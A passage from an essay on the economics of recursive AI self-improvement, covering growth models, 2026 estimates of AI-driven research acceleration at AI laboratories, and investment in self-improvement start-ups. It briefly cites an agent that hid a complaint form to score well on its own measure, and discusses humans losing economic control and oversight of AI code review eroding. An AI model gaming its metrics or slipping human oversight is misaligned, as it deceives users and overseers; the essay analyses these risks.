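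Carvalho also explained how ordinary companies could lose the ability to turn AI down. Suppose an accounting firm replaces its clerks with an AI service that costs $1 million a year and saves it $10 million. Two years later the supplier raises the price to $9 million. The firm may well pay, because its clerks have gone and its rivals use the same service. Step 1 still holds, since the firm prefers paying to closing, but refusing would have been easier if it had kept its clerks. People's skills could also decline. If students expect machines to outperform them, they may put less effort into learning, and machines would then overtake people partly because people had become less skilled.

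Carvalho expected total output to shrink in this scenario, not to take off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a related problem for gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. These scenarios assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. But developers spend enormous sums on each generation of AI and need many paying customers to recover the money. If most of those customers lose their incomes, progress might stall for lack of demand. The no-demand argument would then be right about the Singularity, but only after most people had lost control of the economy. Armies and very rich owners might still pay for the next generation, however, in which case progress could continue.

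### Cheap labour or an intelligence explosion

None of these arguments requires an intelligence explosion. *Ascended Economy?* explicitly assumes there won't be one soon. Kulveit and colleagues need only incremental improvements, as long as these continue until machines can replace people in most roles. Carvalho assumes AI about as capable as a person, together with capable robots. Pueyo assumes superintelligence and cites a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. But the argument about competition doesn't depend on machines improving themselves, because the arithmetic of reinvestment would be the same for a company with no human owners and no superintelligence.

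Some of these scenarios need more than cheap machine labour. The island's workers lose their wages as soon as robots can do their jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive. But if robots fill the factory at Alexander's battery company while a person still runs it and other people own it, the profits still go to people, who use them for what they want. His scenario also requires machines to manage and invest, and to do it well enough that owners stop checking. If machines couldn't do one of these jobs, some people would stay in the economy, but the rest might still be out of work.

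An intelligence explosion would mostly change the timing. Voters and owners would have fewer years to notice a problem and pass laws, and it would be harder to check whether machines' advice was honest. Without an explosion, people might still lose control of the economy over several decades, slowly enough to follow the change as it happened. That would not be a Singularity by the strict definition, and it could happen without anyone choosing a self-improving system.

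## 1998 to 2026: whether growth could run away if people did choose it

If companies choose self-improving systems and keep paying for them, the no-demand argument fails, but growth still might not run away. Each improvement could take more resources than the last, or the rest of the economy could be too slow to use it. Economists have models of both possibilities that are simple enough to work through by hand, and they now have a few measurements to put into them.

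### What the worst investment would have to earn

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power, which was doubling about every two years. He based his answer on how people use capital, which includes skills as well as machines. They can use it to make things they want, or invest it to make more capital. They take the best investment projects first, so the more they invest, the worse the last project is.

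For 1995 he estimated that 34 percent of capital went into making more capital. He also assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors kept half of what their projects earned, and that the rest went to other people, such as those who copied the results. People discount the future by about 3 percent a year, and the population was growing by 1.4 percent. With those figures, his equations give the return that the worst project must earn:

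return = (3% − 1.4%) / (50% − fraction invested)

At 34 percent invested, the worst project funded has to return 10 percent a year, and the economy grows by 34 percent of that, or 3.4 percent. At 45 percent invested, the worst project has to return 32 percent, and growth is about 14 percent. At 49 percent, the figures are 160 percent and 78 percent. Enormous growth is possible, but only if technology supplies so many excellent projects that even the worst one funded has a very high return.

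Hanson found it hard to see how a single invention could make growth run away. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but training somebody who understood both computers and a particular business took as long as ever. Even free electricity would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. He thought all new technologies together might produce very fast growth in about a century and a half.

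His model also complicates Vinge's appeal to competition. Nobody owns the right to attempt most projects, so rivals race to be first and start as soon as a project looks barely profitable. Starting that early uses up the extra value the project would have had if everybody had waited. Competition can therefore get a machine built sooner without making the economy grow faster.

In the model, growth also couldn't run away if investments had net negative externalities, meaning they did other people more harm than good. Investors would then keep more than 100 percent of what their projects earned for society, and the fraction invested could never get close to that. Investors might still get rich in a boom, mainly at other people's expense, but that boom wouldn't be a Singularity of this kind.

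### Two jumps in ten thousand years

By 2008 Hanson had a candidate for an invention that was broad enough. In his essay for IEEE Spectrum he estimated that the number of human hunter-gatherers had doubled about every 250,000 years. After people took up farming about 10,000 years ago, the doubling time fell to about 900 years, and after the industrial revolution world output came to double about every 15. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (The essay gives a week to a month, which is faster than its own figures imply.)

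Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and the older figures are rough. Hanson's economic reasoning is more useful. Manufacturing made up less than 10 percent of the American economy, so even vastly better factories wouldn't transform it. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human workers would affect nearly everything. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, but a factory could make machine workers as fast as they were needed. Machine workers would also get cheaper as fast as computers do.

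This doesn't require machines that are cleverer than people or that improve themselves. Hanson thought the most likely kind was a working copy of a human brain. He also expected economic growth to settle at a new, much higher rate instead of speeding up for ever, which is not quite explosive growth. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, pointed out that a savings account paying 1 percent grows exponentially and never makes its owner unimaginably rich. But an economy that doubled every month would also be growing exponentially, and people would probably struggle to follow it.

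### One machine against the market

J. Storrs Hall wrote the Foresight Institute essay about an AI's budget in 2009. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on AI and related sciences. He argued that a single AI as capable as one of them would add almost nothing to their progress by working on itself, so it would do better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware every year with its salary. It would never reach a point where improving on its own made sense, because the companies it bought from would also be using AIs and would improve just as fast.

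Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers resigned and spent their salaries on running AI copies of themselves. Cheaper hardware would let them run more copies each year, and better software would make each copy more effective. After ten years, the copies would do the work of about 5 billion people. Hall called this an upper limit on how fast self-improvement could go.

Hall's upper limit is strange because he assumed that hardware and software would keep improving at their old rates, so 5 billion researchers would achieve the same percentage improvement each year as 30,000 had. That might be right if ideas get harder to find very quickly, but Hall was assuming the point in dispute.

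His argument about trade is better, though it applies only to an AI working alone. An industry in which AIs sell improvements to one another could still improve itself very quickly. Whether one project could outgrow everybody else was a central question in Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's institute later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that useful knowledge consists of many small pieces, which thousands of firms develop and then sell, copy or leak. Yudkowsky thought the history of firms was a poor guide, because no firm had ever been able to redesign the brains of its staff.

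For example, suppose a chip company's engineers need 18 months to double the speed of a chip, and then start running as software on the new chip. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after takes 4.5, and so on. However many doublings follow the first, they all fit into another 18 months. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes twice as much thought as the last, every doubling takes 18 months. If each takes three times as much, the second takes 27 months and progress slows down, even though the engineers keep getting faster.

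So the result depends on how fast the problems get harder compared with how fast the engineers improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identified it as the key issue.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists already had an equation for this comparison. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe research in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied it to AI. It gives the rate at which researchers produce new ideas:

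new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as technology advances.

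If AI does the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises with technology if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. In the table below, λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| Researchers | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
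| Fixed number of people | 0.8 | 12 months | 20.9 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| AI | 1.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| AI | 1.0 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| AI | 0.8 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so the equation must stop being true before then. The three AI rows start out almost alike, but a modest difference in β determines whether progress eventually fades or runs away, and nobody has measured β for AI research with any precision.

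I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues used the equation to show that it wouldn't necessarily follow. In the second row, AI does all the research, but each doubling still takes longer than the last.

David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* lists falling returns as one of several reasons to doubt a Singularity. He thinks people who predict such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence. The best-known example of falling returns is again the computer chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

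Even so, ideas getting harder to find would stop runaway growth only if the difficulty rose faster than the number of researchers. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, roughly a millionfold increase. If the number of researchers had risen in proportion, as it might if they were programs running on those chips, there would have been a million times as many researchers for work that needed 18 times as many.

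Thorstad still has a reasonable answer. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, and the supply of researchers wasn't the only limit on their progress, which also required factories that have become far more expensive. A million times as many transistors may also be worth much less than a million times as much thinking.

### Naam's square roots

Naam believed that the problems get harder too fast for a take-off, and he gave an example in his 2014 post. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can solve a design problem twice as hard as the team could. Because difficulty rises with the square, the AI's successor is only √2 times as intelligent as the AI, a gain of about 41 percent. That successor can solve problems 1.41 times as hard as the AI could, so the next one is √1.41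 times as intelligent, a gain of about 19 percent. The gain after that is about 9 percent. However many generations follow, the gains multiply to less than 2, so the first AI's descendants never become twice as intelligent as it was.

Naam included a reader's graph of other cases and concluded that growth would take off only if difficulty rose linearly or very nearly so. The same calculation works for any power.

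| Difficulty rises with intelligence to the power | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Limit of all gains together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 19% | 9% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 59% | 36% | 23% | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 88% | 77% | 68% | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

The row for 1.1 shows why "no take-off" can mislead. Each generation's gain is smaller than the last, but intelligence levels off only at about a thousand times that of the first AI. The total gain after ten generations is already about 71-fold, so the eventual levelling off would hardly matter to people living through it.

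The calculation is also too pessimistic because it gives each designer only one attempt. If a designer is as clever as the one before, the formula gives a gain of zero, so a team whose members never got cleverer could never improve on its first product. Real engineers keep improving their products without getting cleverer, because they learn from the last version and have more time. In Jones's equation, by contrast, a fixed number of researchers keeps making progress forever, at a falling rate. Naam's example illustrates diminishing returns well, but it doesn't establish how large they are, and he chose the square by analogy with problems in chemistry.

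### Weak links

Even very fast progress in one activity may do little for the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production combines many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the automated ones become cheap and plentiful, and their share of spending shrinks. Growth then depends on the tasks machines still can't do well. If machines can eventually do every task, including research, growth can become explosive.

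Economists now often call the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If AI made software free, but software couldn't replace anything else, the people and equipment that produced it could produce other things. Output would rise from 100 to 100 divided by 0.98, or by about 2 percent. Making the products of six industries that size free would add about 14 percent.

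By the same arithmetic, free labour would triple the output of an economy in which wages are two-thirds of all costs, but only once. Growth after that would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines, and on land, energy and planning permission.

The weak link can also be inside AI research. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. If a laboratory had a million brilliant AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred experiments a day, most would be waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

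In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, looked for signs of an approaching Singularity in economic statistics. One test was whether people spend a growing share of their money on computing, which gets cheaper every year. If computing is a good substitute for other things, people should buy more than twice as much when its price halves, so its share of spending should grow. If it is a poor substitute, its share should shrink. Nordhaus also checked whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether owners of capital were getting a rising share of income.

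Most of the tests came out negative. A few trends, such as capital's rising share of income, pointed toward a Singularity, but they were moving so slowly that it would be something like a century away. His data predate the current AI systems. As a rough update, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a July 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, described recent productivity growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing, and said that AI hadn't significantly disrupted employment.

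Tests like these would detect a Singularity late, because they use national statistics, which measure AI's effect on the whole economy. For example, the second and last rows of the table of doubling times would look much the same for the first two years. A speedup in AI research inside a few companies might not affect the productivity of hairdressers and hospitals until much later.

### Estimates from 2026

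Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research had already reached the point where it could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training methods had each roughly tripled annually. They inferred that if efficiency doubles, research effort must also double or progress slows.

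They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. So progress sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, or about 15 percent per point. Under this model, Anthropic, which makes Claude, would have met the condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, a one-point gain, had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues had only weak evidence for the actual figure. In an Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues thought was very likely too high. Even if the estimate were right, that gain had taken about 16 points of improvement, or 9 percent per point. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by 48 percent rather than the required 100 percent, so the loop would be a little over half as strong as it needs to be. They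 added that the gain per point had probably been rising, so an average over the period may be out of date.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on Noahpinion in September 2026, thought the loop was much weaker and estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In another survey, by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Using 1.4 instead of 4 in Cunningham's calculation gives about 2 percent per point, which means the loop would need to be about seven times stronger, within Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

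Naam also looked at OpenAI's published figures for its own research tasks. He worked out that its models, without help, succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. He expected models of that quality to manage tasks of four hours or more on the usual tests. If nobody corrects the mistakes, a project of 20 short tasks, each with an 80 percent chance of success, has about a 1 percent chance of being completed correctly.

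That is good evidence that AI couldn't yet replace the researchers. But AI can speed up research a lot while people correct the mistakes. In early November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, although people were still in charge of the work.

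The measurement is less solid than the range suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that outsiders can't check the measurement fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some of the increase shows up only in models Anthropic hasn't released. That may be why Naam, writing two months earlier, saw no sign of acceleration.

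If the figure is right, it is evidence against the view that bottlenecks had already cancelled out AI's help. It doesn't prove that progress is running away, because one measured doubling is consistent with both a runaway and a speedup that levels off. If AI made research twice as fast this year, 2.2 times as fast next year and 2.3 times as fast the year after, progress would have doubled in speed and then nearly stopped accelerating. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

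Economists disagree about which is likelier. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarised an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The same post quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to master AI research as suddenly as it mastered mathematics, because in both fields it can try things thousands of times and check the answers. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists behind the 15 percent figure, took neither side in a note for METR (2026). They called their estimate a very loose first draft and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

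### Getting better at what customers want

A machine could also improve very quickly at things that matter little to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, and broad ones, which the rest of the economy pays for. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient while barely improving at running a hotel.

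Such a spurt could also end early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that one free, the total cost falls only by half. To reduce it further, AI would have to improve the second process, where it may well be harder to tell whether a change has worked.

*The Goodhart Singularity* connects this to demand by arguing that useful improvement needs signals from real customers. The title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The agent that hid the complaint form had improved by its own measure. Likewise, a system that spent a month improving itself against tests, with no customers, might end up with excellent scores and a worse product.

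Feedback from customers is also slow. A program can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but a law firm may not find out for five years whether a contract was well drafted, because nobody tests it until there is a dispute. If getting better at drafting contracts depends on this feedback, a thousand times more thinking won't make improvement anywhere near a thousand times faster. And if a self-improving system needs customers, it has to keep them reasonably happy, which supports the no-demand argument.

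But this works only for products whose quality outsiders must judge. When the product is a better AI researcher, the laboratory is its own customer and can test a new training method by training a model with it. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where one would expect acceleration first. Progress on those tasks might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover how to learn from far fewer examples. A model that needed only three disputed contracts instead of three thousand would depend much less on its customers' patience.

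### Where buyers appear in the equations

Most of this work leaves out buyers. Jones's equation includes researchers and ideas but nobody who pays for them. Naam's square roots describe what each machine could design, whether or not anybody wants it. Hanson's investors fund any project that offers a competitive return, and he didn't consider whether they might dislike what it produced. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to raising the issue, pointing out that companies might keep employing people to do research that AI could do just as cheaply. But they leave the decision to automate, which is the subject of the no-demand argument, for future work.

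The same paper also models a loop that includes customers. Better AI brings in more money, the money buys more chips, and more chips make better AI. On the paper's figures, and ignoring data, this loop could sustain itself without any help from AI researchers if each extra point on the index raised developers' budgets, and so their chip spending, by about 15 percent. If customers refused to buy, this loop would contribute nothing, and the research loop would have to be strong enough by itself.

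For now, most of the money comes from investors, who are guessing what customers will pay later. Customers could therefore lose interest for some time before developers felt it, and frightened investors could stop the spending even if customers were happy. People who are neither customers nor investors can also block projects. Local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

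A developer that already had its chips could continue for a while without selling anything, as long as it could pay for electricity. In the table of doubling times, two years of this would produce 2.2 doublings in the case that runs away and 1.9 in the case that fades, so the developer would gain little extra from being in the runaway case. After six years, the figures are 10.8 and 4.6 doublings, or about 1,800-fold against 24-fold, but someone would have had to pay for the electricity until then.

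## 2023 to 2026: companies that pay for AI that improves AI

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published figures on how much of their research their AI systems do, and investors had put billions of dollars into start-ups that exist mainly to make AI improve AI. This spending makes it possible to check Bruce Sterling's claim that a Singularity has no business model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they are building

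In October 2025, OpenAI set itself deadlines for building AI that can do research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected the AI to work at the level of an intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028. The Information, a technology news site, called an automated AI researcher the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would do more of the research itself, still under human supervision. OpenAI hopes these systems will make advanced AI cheaper and give more help with making AI safe. It also wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and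 that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

Anthropic published its own account, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their files. By 2026, agents were writing and running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. Anthropic thinks that in the most likely future, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. It considers it plausible but not inevitable that an AI will design its own successor.

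### What the figures count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the records have gaps and other automatic programs wrote some of the remaining lines.

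However, the share of lines attributed to Claude is a poor guide to its share of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Suppose she merged 100 lines a day then and merges 800 now. Up to 160 of those 800 lines aren't attributed to Claude, which is more than the 100 she merged before. She probably isn't typing faster, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much of her old job Claude has taken over. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

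In September, Anthropic published a more relevant figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It put this share at 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

One of the tests in *When AI builds itself* shows how much such results depend on the choice of cases. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human's or the model's next step was better. The best model won 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the human could have done better. On another 127 moments, when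 the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. OpenAI measures how long its agents run, so a single agent running day and night would count as three workdays each day even if it produced nothing useful. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explained, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates OpenAI tracked generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

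A company can automate much of its work without its models improving any faster. In its September 2026 system card (a safety document) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace, though according to thezvi the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card's estimate was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's later estimate was higher because it also covered unreleased models.

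In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees gave much more dramatic estimates, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a company speeds up less than its individual workers do.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, the company told investors in an updated share-offering document of 2 November that none of its current models had crossed the threshold but that the company might reach it soon. It also admitted that it had failed to foresee past accelerations. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the policy with METR's findings and thought the company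 had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The secrecy makes the figures harder to trust, but it is some evidence of demand, since a company has little reason to hide a method that no competitor would want.

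It isn't clear whether the company would be more inclined to overstate or understate its figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the June report was "marketing hype". A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, but one that has promised stricter precautions above a threshold also has a reason to report figures below it.

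### Start-ups founded for self-improvement

The start-ups are better evidence about motives, because self-improvement is often the main thing they offer investors. Most had little or nothing to sell when they raised money.

| Company | Money raised | How it plans to earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | Consumer products, promised within quarters |
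| Mirendil | $200 million | A platform that does AI research for other organisations |
| Noeri | $110 million | Specialised systems for businesses that improve with use |

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that the company's 43 staff had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents work on its own models and infrastructure. He also wrote that each person was at least ten times as productive as the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he didn't name. The company had begun sharing early results with a few other firms, but Inc. Russia noted that it had disclosed no products, release dates or business model, so Sterling's remark still applies in that narrow sense.

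Dean's post doesn't use the term "recursive self-improvement", though newmoney's *Discovery Loop*, a Greek report that drew on the Financial Times, described the founders' expertise in those words. Recursive Superintelligence stated its aim more directly, announcing that self-improving AI was the "fastest path to superintelligence". The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that the company had not yet published any concrete technical results. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reported that the company's chief executive, Richard Socher, considers asking one AI to improve another merely improvement. In true self-improvement, he thinks, the machine would come up with the ideas, carry them out and check the results automatically.

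Mirendil's founders left Anthropic in December 2025 to sell AI that helps customers build better AI. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, explained that the large laboratories use AI this way themselves but forbid their customers to do so. With Mirendil's platform, a university biology laboratory could, for example, build a model for finding drug targets without hiring a machine-learning team. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in June, when it had no product. By October it was in talks at a $5 billion valuation, according to Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026).

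Huxiu, a Chinese business site, counted more than $3 billion in funding for self-improvement start-ups in six months, and more than $5 billion since the beginning of the year, though its count was incomplete. The total included $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo. None of the companies had AI that improved AI without people. In Huxiu's view, investors were buying early because they worried that the older method of training ever larger models on more data was producing smaller gains.

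Ideas other than self-improvement also attract money before there is a product. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cited The Economist's count of 29 new AI laboratories that had raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35 percent of the laboratories had released anything commercial. One of the 29, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion and describes a safe superintelligence as its only product.

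An investor can reasonably put money into a company that will probably fail. Suppose a $100 million stake has a 5 percent chance of being worth $4 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The stake is worth $200 million on average. A small chance that the company's software does enormous damage to other people hardly changes the decision, because the investor can't lose more than the $100 million.

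More than 200 individuals also invested in Discovery Loop, including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His investment shows that someone can fear where the technology leads and still fund it. He may think that careful people should do this work if somebody is going to do it anyway.

### Whether the money refutes the argument

Sterling chose Google as his example of a company too commercial to finance a Singularity. Thirteen years later, Google's venture capital arm, GV, co-led the investment in Recursive Superintelligence, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, put money into Discovery Loop. If Sterling meant that no important company would pay for self-improving AI, he was wrong.

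He also meant that nobody important wanted a cataclysm that ended the human era, and that part of his claim is still true. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* says the investors hope for a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that would work first on the science of AI and then on drugs, batteries and nuclear fusion. All the start-ups in the table promise something useful to people, and none offers investors a machine with purposes of its own. This fits the prediction by Charles Stross and Ramez Naam that buyers would want obedient machines.

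Companies are now paying, for ordinary commercial reasons, for a process that might lead to an intelligence explosion. Like Drexler's account of AI services, this spending counts against step 4 of the no-demand argument, the claim that somebody has to choose a system with goals other than its users'. It doesn't test step 2, which concerns such systems.

Customers pay for agents that do office work and write code. Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, raised more than $3 billion in December 2026 at a valuation of $78 billion. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at $78 Billion in New Round* reported that Cognition's annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had grown from $900 million in September to more than $1.4 billion. The clothing retailer Gap uses Devin to find and fix faults on its websites, and estimates that this has saved millions of dollars in sales.

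A retailer like Gap wants a working website, and an agent that can repair that website can also repair the software a laboratory uses to train its next model. Anthropic uses Claude Code to develop Claude, but it also sells it to outside programmers, so it would have a reason to improve the product even if it had no interest in AI that improves AI. Its customers therefore have a derived demand for AI research automation, though most of them probably don't know it.

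The laboratories also have a direct reason to use these agents, because they can be cheap. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, agents tried to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. (People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.)

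By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by usage used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. If OpenAI could have sold that computing to customers instead, it must have expected the computing to be worth more in its own research. This inference is weaker if some of the computing would otherwise have stood idle.

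These buyers still want to direct the machines, as the no-demand argument predicts. Noeri says its systems will explain each improvement they propose and send it to the customer's staff for approval. Anthropic told investors it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without substantial human oversight.

But oversight takes time, as Gwern warned. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer makes the code safer. But Claude now checks much of what Claude writes, and an engineer with eight times as much code to approve will be tempted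 to rely on the automated review.

### What buyers get for their money

In Step 1, people buy what they expect to benefit from, and they may be wrong about the benefit. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent.

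More companies are buying agents, but the share that can find a benefit in their accounts has not grown. It might be too early for the benefit to appear, as it was with computers in Max More's account of slow productivity gains. Companies might also be copying one another. The survey question can't show whether gains are growing at the companies that do benefit, because a firm that gained $1,000 and one that gained $1 billion would both answer yes.

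Research on programming shows more clearly where the gains disappear. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the top of that range, a group of programmers that used to make 100 code changes and 10 releases would now make 280 changes and 13 releases, or more than twice as many changes per release. If total downloads stayed the same, each release would also average fewer downloads.

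One would expect this if testing, reviewing and deciding what to build are weak links. It is also a reason for caution about the laboratories' figures, since Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is a measure of activity too. A laboratory might convert activity into results better than most firms do, because many of its improvements are easy to test, but outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's own account for much of the evidence.

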